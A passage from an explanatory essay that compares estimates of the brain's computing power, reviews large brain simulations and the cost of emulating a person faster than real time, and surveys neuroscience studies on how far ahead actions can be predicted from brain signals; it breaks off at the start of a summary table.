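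Paul Christiano gave Carlsmith an argument based on ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules a second, and Christiano was very confident that it needs at least ten of them to do as much useful computing as one floating-point operation. That would limit the brain's useful computing to the equivalent of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith notes that arguments like this depend on how wasteful the brain's parts are and hardly use Landauer's principle. He thinks a computer is very unlikely to need more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s to perform tasks as well as the brain, but he doesn't regard that as a strict physical limit.

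### Counting messages between neurons

A computer also has to move information around. Engineers measure how well supercomputers do this in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The test uses a huge graph, which is a network of points joined by lines called edges. The computer starts at one point and searches outwards along the edges until it has reached every point it can. Its score is the number of edges it follows per second.

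AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) treats the brain as a graph of this kind, with neurons as the points and synapses as the edges. Each spike that arrives at a synapse counts as one traversed edge:

(1.8 to 3.2) × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes a second = 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

In 2014 the fastest supercomputer on this test reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, near the bottom of that range. The record in the November 2025 ranking was 4.1 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, well inside the range. NVIDIA reports that this run used 8,192 of its H100 processors on a graph with 35 trillion edges. The brain has five to nine times as many synapses as that graph has edges.

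AI Impacts regards its figure as the least communication a computer would need to simulate a brain's neurons and their firing. The figure leaves out signals inside neurons, such as those in the dendrites, and assumes that a spike carries about as much information as one step along an edge. It is also less independent of the estimates based on synapse counts than it looks. Both methods multiply the number of synapses by the firing rate, so a firing rate that is ten times too low makes both results ten times too low.

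Christiano suggested estimating the brain's computing from its communication. He roughly estimates that the brain sends 10¹¹ bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ over long distances. NVIDIA's V100, an older processor that does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, moves 10¹² bytes a second to and from its own memory and 3 × 10¹¹ to other chips. If we know only that two machines are about equally good at communication, our best guess is that they are about equally good at computing too. By that reasoning, the brain does no more computing than the V100. But we also know that cells and silicon have very different physical constraints, so the balance between communication and computing could easily differ.

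### Why the estimates differ so much

| Method | Author and year | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, edges and movement | Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ instructions a second | Enough for the brain's tasks |
| Retina, predicting spikes | Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ FLOP/s | Enough for the tasks, if the networks are accurate enough |
| Visual cortex | Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Enough for the tasks |
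| Synapses and spikes | Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Enough for the tasks |
| Levels 4 to 6 | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10¹⁸–10²⁵ FLOP/s | Enough for an emulation, if that level is detailed enough |
| Energy | Carlsmith, 2020 | 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s | Upper bound for the tasks, assuming one operation per erased bit |
| Communication | AI Impacts, 2015 | 1.8 × 10¹³–6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS | Lower bound on communication for simulating neurons and their firing |

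Much of the spread in the estimates comes from the difference between matching what a brain can do and reproducing how it does it. Carlsmith shows how large this difference can be by applying the same methods to the V100, a chip with about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors that runs at about 10⁹ cycles a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might allow one operation per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the 10¹⁴ it can do. The larger number might be right for tracking every transistor, but it would be far too high for getting the same results as the chip.

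This is why Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10²⁵ can be more than a thousand times the energy limit without contradicting it. The limit applies to the computing needed for the brain's tasks, whereas a detailed emulation also has to calculate things the brain doesn't, such as the concentrations of chemicals in John Smith's neurons.

Some of the disagreement remains even when everyone is asking the same question. The retina estimates alone range from 10¹² to 10²⁰, depending on the retina model and the method of scaling it up.

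### Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts

Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil combined figures like these with the falling price of computing to forecast when machines would have as much computing power as a brain. In the 1980s, Moravec put the brain at 10¹³ operations a second and expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030. He was right, if anything a little cautious, because in 2020 Carlsmith listed the V100, which is ten times that fast, at about $10,000.

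After raising his estimate to 10¹⁴, Moravec forecast that a $1,000 machine would reach that figure by about 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines to be powerful enough in the 2020s. NVIDIA's RTX 5090 graphics card went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999 and does about 10¹⁴ operations a second on 32-bit numbers. The forecast was close, although the card costs twice his target price and has to be installed in a computer.

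In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil discussed several estimates of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ calculations a second. One came from software that locates sounds, which needed 10¹¹ calculations a second to match a region he put at about a thousandth of the brain. Scaling up gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. To be safe he used 10¹⁶, and expected supercomputers to reach it by about 2010 and $1,000 computers by about 2020. The first forecast was off by about a year, as Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 2011. The second was much too early, as even the RTX 5090 graphics card falls short by a factor of about 100 on 32-bit numbers, though it is much faster with less precise ones.

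TOP500 (2026), a ranking of supercomputers, lists China's LineShine first in November 2026 at 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 22,000 times Moravec's estimate for the brain and 220 times Kurzweil's.

Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that a fast enough computer would also need the right software. Moravec expected large computers in factories to train programs that smaller robots would then copy and run. Training can take far more computing than running the trained program. Carlsmith describes an image classifier that took a billion times as many operations to train as it needs to classify one picture. Kurzweil expected much of the software to come from studying how the brain works, but the leading AI systems of 2026 got most of their abilities from training on data, without a detailed copy of any brain.

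## Does a computer with the brain's FLOP/s run a brain?

LineShine, the fastest computer in the TOP500 ranking, has about 2,200 times the speed that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain at its tasks. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used about four-fifths of the machine to simulate a network with as many neurons as a human brain. That part of LineShine can in theory do 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, but the simulation ran at 2.4 × 10¹⁶, or about 1 per cent of that. It produced spike patterns meant to resemble those of a resting brain, but it did not produce any behaviour.

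The whole machine reaches about 80 per cent of its theoretical peak on the TOP500 test, which is to solve a huge set of equations. The processors do well on that test because they can do a lot of arithmetic with each number they fetch from memory, whereas simulating a brain involves very little arithmetic with each number.

### Memory and the movement of data

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple neurons takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra, one of the best chips of 2025, is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. The simulation therefore needs four to seven of these chips to fit in memory, and the chips have to exchange spikes with one another.

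Simulating a human brain takes far more memory. For each synapse, the computer has to store which neuron it leads to, which takes 37 bits because there are 86 billion neurons. Adding one byte for the synapse's weight and one for the delay before a spike arrives brings the total to about 7 bytes per synapse. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the whole brain takes 700 to 7,000 terabytes.

The computer also has to move these numbers to its arithmetic units. When a spike arrives at a synapse, the computer fetches the weight, adds it to a voltage, and may not need that weight again for a second or more. By contrast, a chip running a language model for 100 users at once can fetch each weight once and use it 100 times. AI chips are built for this kind of reuse, so their arithmetic is much faster than their memory. The V100, for example, can do 100 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. If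 every operation needs a new one-byte weight, 99 per cent of its arithmetic capacity is idle.

Some programmers save memory by regenerating the synapses when they are needed instead of storing them. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the weights in his brain simulation, so he regenerated the wiring at every time step. Feng and colleagues' program regenerates a neuron's connections whenever it fires, using a random seed that always gives the same result. In a test on less than 1 per cent of the brain, this method and a more compact index together reduced the memory needed to 22 per cent of the original amount.

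The method works only because the connections were random. John Smith's memories of his late wife presumably depend on particular connections, and no short seed would reproduce them. The method also requires synapses that never change, so the simulated brain can't learn.

Numerical precision also complicates the comparison. LineShine's rating counts operations on 64-bit numbers, while makers of AI chips usually advertise speeds for numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The V100 is about 16 times as fast on 16-bit matrices as on ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. Short numbers are probably precise enough for synapses, which seem to store only about 5 bits each, but they can cause errors in calculating a neuron's voltage. Suppose the computer keeps three significant digits and the voltage is −65.0 millivolts. If each time step should add 0.01 millivolts, the computer rounds the result back to −65.0 every time,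 so after 100 steps the voltage is a full millivolt too low.

### Two electricity bills for the same brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, once tried to work out how much electricity a simulated brain would use. He took Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and assumed that a computer does about 5 × 10⁹ operations per joule, a figure he seems to have got from a list of supercomputers:

10¹⁵ ÷ (5 × 10⁹) = 200,000 watts

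At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $20 an hour. Jacob Cannell, who had argued years earlier that intelligence is simulation, replied that this figure was about a thousand times too high. He pointed out that NVIDIA's A100 can do more than 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second on 250 watts, which costs about 2.5 cents an hour.

Cannell also counted fewer operations. He and Carlsmith agreed that about 10¹⁴ spikes arrive at synapses every second, but Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations per spike and Cannell allowed only one. Cannell's count would require a tenth of an A100's capacity, or 25 watts, close to the 20 watts the brain uses.

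Byrnes guessed that most of the gap came from comparing different kinds of operation. The A100 reaches its peak speed when it multiplies matrices, while his supercomputer figure probably reflected work on arbitrary numbers fetched from memory. He agreed that the A100 was the better guide. He also suspected that a simulation adapted to silicon might need less than one operation per spike.

But a simulated brain has to fetch its weights from memory. Cannell himself said in another discussion that chips like the A100 can do 100 or even 1,000 operations for every number they fetch. At that ratio, an A100 that does 10¹⁵ operations a second can fetch only 10¹² to 10¹³ weights a second, so keeping up with 10¹⁴ spikes a second would take 10 to 100 chips and 2.5 to 25 kilowatts.

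Storing the brain takes even more chips. An A100 has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, so even at one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses would fill 1,250 of them. At 250 watts each, they would use about 310 kilowatts, which is more than Byrnes's original figure. They would probably use less in practice, because they would often be waiting for data. Still, the estimate for the same brain on the same chip ranges from 25 watts to about 310 kilowatts, depending on whether we count memory as well as arithmetic.

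### The largest simulations so far

Most large simulations use a simple neuron model called leaky integrate-and-fire. Each neuron has a single voltage, which moves up or down when spikes arrive and otherwise leaks back towards its resting value. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. The model has no dendrites or separate ion channels.

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) describes a simulation of 86 billion of these neurons, with 47.8 trillion synapses, on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), another account of the project, lists older simulations for comparison. One,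 on Japan's K computer, had 1.86 billion neurons and took 2,481 seconds per simulated second.

Feng and colleagues' model has 100 trillion synapses, twice as many as the 2024 simulation. They report that the main part of their computation ran for about 49 minutes, but they don't give a slowdown factor.

The most detailed of the large simulations is of a mouse's whole cortex, which researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute in Seattle ran in 2025 on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. According to Neulite's *Publication*, a page about the software they used, the model had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Each neuron was modelled as a branching tree of compartments, so the simulation is closer to Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5 than to level 4. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) reports that it ran about 32 times slower than real time.

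Human-scale simulations on JUPITER, a German supercomputer, are still only planned. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports that researchers at Jülich have shown that a network the size of the human cortex can run on it. But *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) only estimates from memory use that 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses would fit. The largest network the team ran had 230 million neurons and used 1,024 GPUs on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer.

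They also simulated 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex. The model represents each area by a one-square-millimetre patch with a realistic density of neurons, and it ran about 15 times slower than real time.

At the other end of the scale, *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a model of the whole fruit fly brain, with about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Unlike the larger models, it uses the wiring of a real animal, which other researchers had mapped synapse by synapse.

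| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Detail per neuron | Hardware | Slowdown factor | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly, whole brain | 10⁵ | 5 × 10⁷ | One voltage | One GPU is enough | – | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Macaque, patches of visual cortex | 4.1 million | 24 billion | One voltage | 32 GPUs | 15 | None |
| Mouse, whole cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Many compartments | 145,728 nodes of Fugaku | 32 | None |
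| Human scale, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | One voltage | 14,012 GPUs | 65–119 | One man's ratings of pictures, using his recorded brain signals |
| Human scale, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | One voltage | 18,432 nodes of LineShine | – | None |

The fly model is the smallest in the table but has the strongest results on behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models of this kind have correctly predicted how neurons respond and what some circuits do when a fly feeds or grooms itself. Nobody has a wiring map of the human brain on which to base the human-scale models, and more computing power doesn't supply one.

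### Do the FLOP/s estimates predict the slowdown?

The macaque model offers a simple test of Carlsmith's method. With 24.2 billion synapses, one spike a second and 100 operations per spike, the high end of his range, the model should need:

24.2 × 10⁹ × 1 × 100 ≈ 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s

Golosio and colleagues ran the model on 32 V100s, which have a combined peak of about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is about 1,300 times the estimated requirement, yet the model ran 15 times slower than real time. Peak FLOP/s alone would therefore overpredict its speed by a factor of about 20,000.

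Some of this gap arises because the V100 reaches its peak speed only on low-precision matrix operations. Much of the rest comes from moving data. Golosio and colleagues say the main bottleneck in large networks of simple neurons is sending spikes from one part of the computer to another. A program written for this one network might also be much faster than theirs, which has to work for many different models.

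The human-scale simulation of 2024 shows the same thing. Its 47.8 trillion synapses each receive 7 spikes per simulated second, or about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ spikes in total. Simulating one second took 65 seconds on 14,012 GPUs, so each GPU handled about 370 million spikes a second. At 1.1 billion clock cycles a second, that is about one spike every three cycles, although a GPU can usually do thousands of operations per cycle.

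Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication are good enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, so these results don't refute his estimates, but they show that a computer with the right number of FLOP/s can be far too slow. For simulations of simple neurons, the time it takes to deliver spikes is a better guide to speed than the amount of arithmetic.

For the mouse cortex, we can compare the arithmetic itself. Feng and colleagues cite an estimate that the Fugaku simulation ran at 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 2 per cent of what the machine can do. With a slowdown factor of 32, each simulated second took:

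7.31 × 10¹⁵ × 32 ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations

That is 2.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for each of the 9 million neurons. If a human brain needed as much per neuron, its 86 billion neurons would take about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in real time. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimate for level 5 was 10²² FLOP/s, which holds up well, at least for this kind of program. The scaled-up figure is probably too high, because it treats the tiny neurons of the cerebellum like those of the cortex.

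It is also about 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range, but his range estimates the FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks. The mouse simulation can't test that range because it doesn't do any of a mouse's tasks.

### John's wiring and the state of his brain

Even with a fast enough computer, the forecasters couldn't emulate John without data about his own brain.

Lu and colleagues' 2024 simulation is the closest anyone has come to simulating a brain at full scale from one person's data. They scanned a member of their team and divided his brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide, with about 830,000 neurons in each cube of cortex. The scans gave them the amount of grey matter in each cube and the strength of the connections between cubes. They chose at random which neurons connected to which, then adjusted the synapses until the model's activity matched scans of his brain at rest.

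Lu and colleagues then tested the model on a task in which the man looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant he found each one, from 0 to 10. They used the scanner signals from a visual area of his brain to work out what input to give the model, and let the activity spread through the rest of the simulated brain. Finally, they converted the simulated activity into predicted ratings, using a statistical formula they had fitted to his real brain activity and ratings. The predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.575 with his actual ratings, so they accounted for about a third of the variation.

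This is weak evidence that a brain-scale simulation can predict a person. The simulation couldn't start until the man had looked at the picture, because it needed signals from his brain. The formula had also used his ratings before it predicted them. A fairer test would use new pictures and compare the model with a simple guess, such as the average rating other people gave.

Lu and colleagues also found that they didn't need 86 billion neurons to match the scans. They tuned a version of the model with 200 million neurons, 430 times fewer, and 100 synapses per neuron, and larger versions gave very similar scanner signals. This counts against premise 4, although scanner signals average over huge numbers of neurons, and an emulation might need details that those averages hide.

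A real emulation would start from a map of John's synapses. The largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it contains about 16,000 identified cells, and that people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons. Images of a whole human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes.

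*Building Brains on a Computer*, by Schons, cites a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust which estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. A human brain produces 2,000 to 2,800 times as much image data, so imaging one would cost roughly $400 billion to $840 billion at present prices. The report estimated that checking the traced neurons by hand would add $7 billion to $21 billion for the mouse brain. Software has since cut the number of errors that people have to correct by a factor of ten or more, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that checking now costs about as much as imaging, at least for small volumes.

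For a forecaster, the mapping method is a worse problem than the price. To map John's synapses, researchers would have to remove his brain, preserve it chemically and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, so he would be dead and have no future behaviour to predict.

Even a perfect wiring map would leave out much of what the simulation needs. Electron microscopes show where the synapses are but reveal little about which chemicals and receptors those synapses use, so the strength of a synapse is partly a guess. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* describes a model of one hemisphere, with 3.5 million neurons, in which some gaps are filled with wiring rules from other species. The model matched some features of real brain activity only after the researchers strengthened the connections between areas.

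The forecasters also need the state of John's brain on the night in question. His wiring might include the memory of a trip to Vietnam, but whether he is thinking about it then depends on which neurons are active and on recent changes in his synapses. No method has yet recorded every spike from even 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain. In mice, researchers can follow about a million neurons at once, roughly 1 per cent of the brain, but their method is too slow to catch many individual spikes. Human recordings cover much less of the brain and are made only in patients who need electrodes for medical reasons.

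The Allen Institute's *how far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that a human emulation is probably a few decades away. AI could shorten that time, since it already does much of the tracing. But faster tracing wouldn't let anyone read out a living person's synapses, which the machine around John's home can do in Krumm and Müller's thought experiment.

### What it costs to run ahead

Suppose the forecasters did have an emulation of John. They would have to run it faster than real time and more than once. If they want to influence him, they also need to know how he would respond to different things they might do. The computing they need is therefore:

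FLOP/s for one brain × speed-up × alternative actions × runs per action

For example, they might compare 100 things they could say to John, run each simulation ten times as fast as he thinks, and repeat it 100 times with slightly different starting states. With Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for one brain, that comes to:

10¹⁵ × 10 × 100 × 100 = 10²⁰ FLOP/s

A one-minute conversation would then take six seconds to explore, and eight hours of John's night would take 48 minutes. With 100 runs, the standard error on each probability would be at most 5 percentage points.

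By peak speed, the largest AI clusters of 2026 are fast enough. NVIDIA's H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so 100,000 of them reach 10²⁰. The AI company xAI had a cluster of about that size in 2024, and much larger ones have been built since. LineShine would fall short by a factor of about 45. The power needed again depends on whose efficiency figure we use. At the A100's peak efficiency, 10²⁰ FLOP/s takes 25 megawatts, and at Byrnes's 5 × 10⁹ operations per joule it takes 20 gigawatts, about as much as 20 large nuclear reactors produce.

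If the simulation reached only 1 per cent of the chips' peak, as on LineShine, the forecasters would need 10²² FLOP/s of peak speed, or 10 million H100s. Running many copies of John at once could reduce this, because the copies could share weights fetched from memory. At one spike a second, a neuron fires in about one copy in 1,000 during any millisecond. With 10,000 copies, about ten need the same weights in the same millisecond, so the computer could use each fetched weight ten times instead of once. This works only while the copies have the same synapses, and their weights gradually diverge if they learn different things.

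Speeding up a run is harder than adding more runs. Ten thousand separate runs can go on ten thousand separate computers, but the steps of one run have to happen in order. At ten times real time, the computer has 100 microseconds for each simulated millisecond, and in that time thousands of processors have to update their neurons and exchange spikes. Feng and colleagues gain some time because spikes in a real brain take a while to arrive. Their program sends a spike early, while the processors are busy with other work, and holds it until the right step. Even so, when they doubled the number of nodes for a model of half a brain, the efficiency fell from 93 to 71 per cent, because the processors no longer had enough other work to do while spikes were being sent.

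At its best, the 2024 simulation ran 65 times slower than real time, so it would take about three weeks to simulate John's night. It would have to run 87 times faster to finish by dawn and 650 times faster to reach ten times real time.

The total also depends heavily on what the forecasters want to know. If they only want to predict tomorrow's breakfast and don't plan to interfere, there is one "action" and the simulation has to run only a third faster than John. A hundred runs would then take about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Cannell's persuader, who tests a million possible posts on a simulated reader, needs more computation. If each post takes a minute to read and is tested 100 times, that is 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 17 hours at 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

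Planning several remarks ahead makes the required compute grow much faster. With 100 possible remarks at each of three points in a conversation, there are a million combinations, and the requirement rises from 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ FLOP/s. Chess programs limit the same growth by dropping unpromising lines early. A persuader could do this too, but would need a quick way to identify unpromising remarks without running the full simulation.

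A more detailed simulation needs more computing power. If John's choices depend on the currents in his dendrites, and one brain therefore takes Sandberg and Bostrom's 10²² FLOP/s, the example with 100 remarks and 100 runs takes 10²⁷ FLOP/s, or the peak speed of a trillion H100s. These demands already affect ordinary neuroscience. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* describes simulations of individual spikes as poorly suited to repeated runs with different settings, or to fitting a model to one person. It recommends simpler models that track the average activity of groups of neurons.

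## How far ahead can an action be read from the brain or the body?

A robot hand at the University of Tokyo beats people at rock-paper-scissors every time without simulating the player. A high-speed camera films the player's hand as it forms a shape. A computer recognises the shape before the hand has finished and moves the robot's fingers into the shape that wins.

*High-speed Human / Robot Hand Interaction System* (Katsuki, Yamakawa and Ishikawa, 2015) describes a rock-paper-scissors robot that uses an ordinary desktop PC. Every 2 milliseconds, the PC converts the camera's picture to pure black and white, finds a fingertip and counts the colour changes along a line just behind it. Scissors produces four changes because the line crosses two fingers. The player takes about 60 milliseconds to form the shape. The robot starts moving about 30 milliseconds after the player and needs at most another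 30, so the two hands finish at almost the same time and people can't see the delay.

This prediction is exact, but its horizon is only about 30 milliseconds. By the time the robot moves, the player has already chosen and the choice is visible in their fingers. If the robot had to choose its move before the player's fingers moved, the camera wouldn't help, and the robot would win only a third of the games against someone who chose at random. To predict the choice any earlier, a machine has to find signs of it in the brain.

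### Seven seconds ahead

Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008), in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, asked people in a brain scanner to press a button with their left or right index finger whenever they felt the urge, while a screen showed a new letter every half second. After each press, the participants reported which letter had been showing when they made their decision. In almost nine out of ten cases, they chose a letter from the last second before the press.

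The scanner took an image of blood flow in the brain every two seconds, and a program learned which patterns went with left and right presses. In the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, the patterns differed 7 seconds before the decision. Blood flow responds slowly to neural activity, so Soon and colleagues think the neural activity may have differed up to 10 seconds before the decision.

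The program was only about 60 per cent accurate that far ahead, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A review, *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, gives a figure of 55 to 60 per cent. Even at 60 per cent, a forecaster who relied on the program would get a Brier score only slightly better than that of a forecaster who always gave each button a 50 per cent chance.

Even this may overstate how well the program could have predicted a single press. Allefeld, Soon and colleagues (2013) explain in *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks* that the program used patterns combined over a whole run of presses. Data from individual presses would have been noisier.

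They also tried predicting each press from the previous one, without any brain data. People who try to choose freely tend to switch too often, and these participants changed buttons about 65 per cent of the time. A rule based on this habit was right 64 per cent of the time. Allefeld and colleagues warn against comparing this directly with the accuracy of the brain scans, because the rule predicted single presses. But Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, matched that accuracy with a program that used only people's earlier responses.

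The scanner might therefore have picked up traces of the previous choice or of the habit of switching instead of a new decision. Soon and colleagues had checked for this and found no trace of a choice in brain signals during the next trial. Allefeld and colleagues leave the question open.

### Single neurons in the last second

Electrodes inside the brain give a much clearer signal. Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, recorded 1,019 neurons in twelve people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The patients watched a clock hand that circled every 2.6 seconds, pressed a key whenever they liked after the first turn, and reported where the hand had been when they first felt the urge to press. On average, they placed the urge about 0.2 seconds before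 the press.

A program then had to distinguish the activity leading up to the urge from activity 1.5 to 2.5 seconds before the urge. Using 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, the program was right more than 80 per cent of the time at 0.7 seconds before the reported urge, or about 0.9 seconds before the press. Guessing would again be right 50 per cent of the time.

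Fried and colleagues pooled these 256 neurons from several patients and treated them as if they belonged to one brain. In one session they recorded 37 neurons at the same time, and with those the program reached 73 per cent accuracy half a second before the urge.

Fried and colleagues' program mainly detected that a movement was coming, whereas Soon and colleagues' program predicted which button people would press. Three more of Fried's patients could choose which hand to use. The activity of their neurons predicted the choice well above chance, but the recordings covered only 83 neurons.

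An accuracy of 80 per cent is also less useful when the detector has no information about when a movement is due. Suppose somebody presses a key once every 20 seconds, and the detector checks for an approaching press every half second. In each 20-second period, one check should raise an alarm and 39 should not. If the detector is right 80 per cent of the time in both cases, it gives an average of 0.8 correct alarms and 39 × 0.2 = 7.8 false ones per period, so only about one alarm in eleven is correct.

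### Drift towards a threshold

Electrodes on the scalp record a slow build-up of voltage, called the readiness potential, that can start more than a second before people make a movement at a time they choose. Researchers long took it as a sign that the brain had already begun to prepare the movement. If that is right, a good enough detector could predict the movement a second or more ahead.

Schurger, Sitta and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that much of the build-up is random drift. In their model, activity in the brain's movement areas changes a little at every moment:

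new activity = old activity + push − leak × old activity + noise

The push comes from the instruction to move at some point. Suppose the push adds 1 to the activity per unit of time and the leak removes a tenth of the activity. The activity then hovers around 10, where the leak removes as much as the push adds. If the person moves only when the activity reaches 13, a chance run of upward noise has to raise it by the remaining 3.

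This can produce a readiness potential even if the brain made no early decision. Researchers usually find the potential by averaging many recordings aligned to the moment of movement. Each recording ends just after the activity has drifted up to the threshold, so the average rises. At other times the activity drifts up in the same way but falls back, and the average excludes those periods because no movement follows.

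Schurger and colleagues set the model's parameters to match how long people waited before moving, and found that the same parameters also reproduced the shape of the readiness potential. They then tested a new prediction by interrupting people with a click at random moments and telling them to press the button as fast as possible. If activity is always drifting, some clicks should come when it is near the threshold, and people should respond faster to those. The fastest third of responses followed a slow build-up that had begun well before the click, even though people couldn't have known when the click would come.

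On this account, the brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds before the movement. Schurger and colleagues say their results show only that the readiness potential could arise this way. They give the example of someone reading a newspaper with a cup of coffee within reach. We can be fairly sure the reader will take another sip soon, but drift may determine the exact moment. If the reader is equally tempted by a muffin, drift may also determine whether they reach for the coffee or the muffin.

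If they are right, better detectors can't predict a movement much earlier, because two seconds ahead, the noise that will trigger it hasn't happened yet. A brain-scale simulation would have the same problem, because it would have to reproduce that noise exactly, which chaos in the brain probably makes impossible.

A more recent experiment supports the idea that people commit to a movement only shortly before making it. In *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues showed 15 people photographs of nature. In some trials the viewers pressed a button to move on to the next picture, and in others the picture changed by itself after a similar wait. A program used scalp recordings to classify each trial as one kind or the other. It was highly accurate from about 100 milliseconds before the press, but close to chance before that.

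When Jeay-Bizot and colleagues instead compared the activity before a press with activity earlier in the same trial, as Fried and colleagues had done, the program seemed to predict the press much earlier. But it did so even on artificial data with no sign of a coming movement. A slowly drifting signal changes from one second to the next whether or not a movement is coming, and a program can learn to detect that change. Some of Fried and colleagues' early accuracy may therefore come from drift.

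Reviewers of the study objected that 15 people may be too few to reveal weak early signals, and that the program's accuracy was slightly but not significantly above chance earlier. Each prediction also used the preceding half second of data, so the result "at 100 milliseconds" may depend partly on older activity.

The choice between two actions also seems to appear late. In an experiment Jeay-Bizot reported in 2023, people's brains showed preparatory activity a second or more before they pressed a button, but a program couldn't predict which option they would spontaneously choose until very close to the movement. Jeay-Bizot's dissertation, *From intention to action*, concludes that nobody has yet shown that decisions are present in brain data before people are aware of them.

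### Trying to beat the computer

*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes an experiment by Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) in which ten people played a game. They tried to press a button on the floor with one foot while a light was green, winning a point if they succeeded and losing one if they pressed after it had turned red. At first a computer turned the light red at random times, and people won about two trials in three. When the computer instead monitored their scalp signals and turned the light red when it detected preparation to move, they won only about one trial in three.

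They pressed the button despite the red light in about 20 per cent of trials, and in another 15 per cent they began to move but stopped in time. In most of the remaining third they showed no sign of moving, either because they had cancelled the movement early or because the computer had raised a false alarm. A separate brain rhythm that changes before movements suggests that at least some of these were real cancellations.

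People hardly ever moved if the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before their leg muscles would have become active. After that point, which Schultze-Kraft and colleagues call the point of no return, they couldn't avoid starting to move, although they could sometimes stop before reaching the button.

In some trials the computer recorded its prediction without changing the light. Many of these secret predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the person moved. Announcing such a prediction with the light could have made it wrong, as with Scriven's contrarian. The computer could announce a movement and still be right only in the last 200 milliseconds before it started. The experimenters also advise against using such signals to trigger anything critical, because acting that early would take away the person's chance to reconsider.

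### Implants that decode movement and speech

People who can't move or speak can use brain implants to control a computer or their own muscles. One paralysed person played a virtual piano through an implant in the parietal cortex, an area involved in planning movements. The program sometimes seemed to play the tune by itself, before the player had consciously tried to press a key.

Activity in the primary motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles, seems to give less warning of an action. EPFL's *Primary motor cortex and free will* describes a 2025 study by Noel and colleagues of a person with an implant in this area. The neurons responded at about the same time as the person felt the intention to move.

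Speech implants decode words as people try to say them. In 2025 Wairagkar and colleagues described an implant that gave a man with motor neurone disease a synthetic voice. It produced sound within about 25 milliseconds of the brain signals, and listeners understood nearly 60 per cent of the words. The same year, Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that people only imagined saying. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words and help from a language model, their best accuracy was 74 per cent.

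That is far more detail than a choice between two buttons, but it gives almost no advance notice. The implant can decode a word only once the person has it in mind, so it can't predict what they will say a minute later.

### Accuracy against horizon

| Signal | Prediction | Horizon | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
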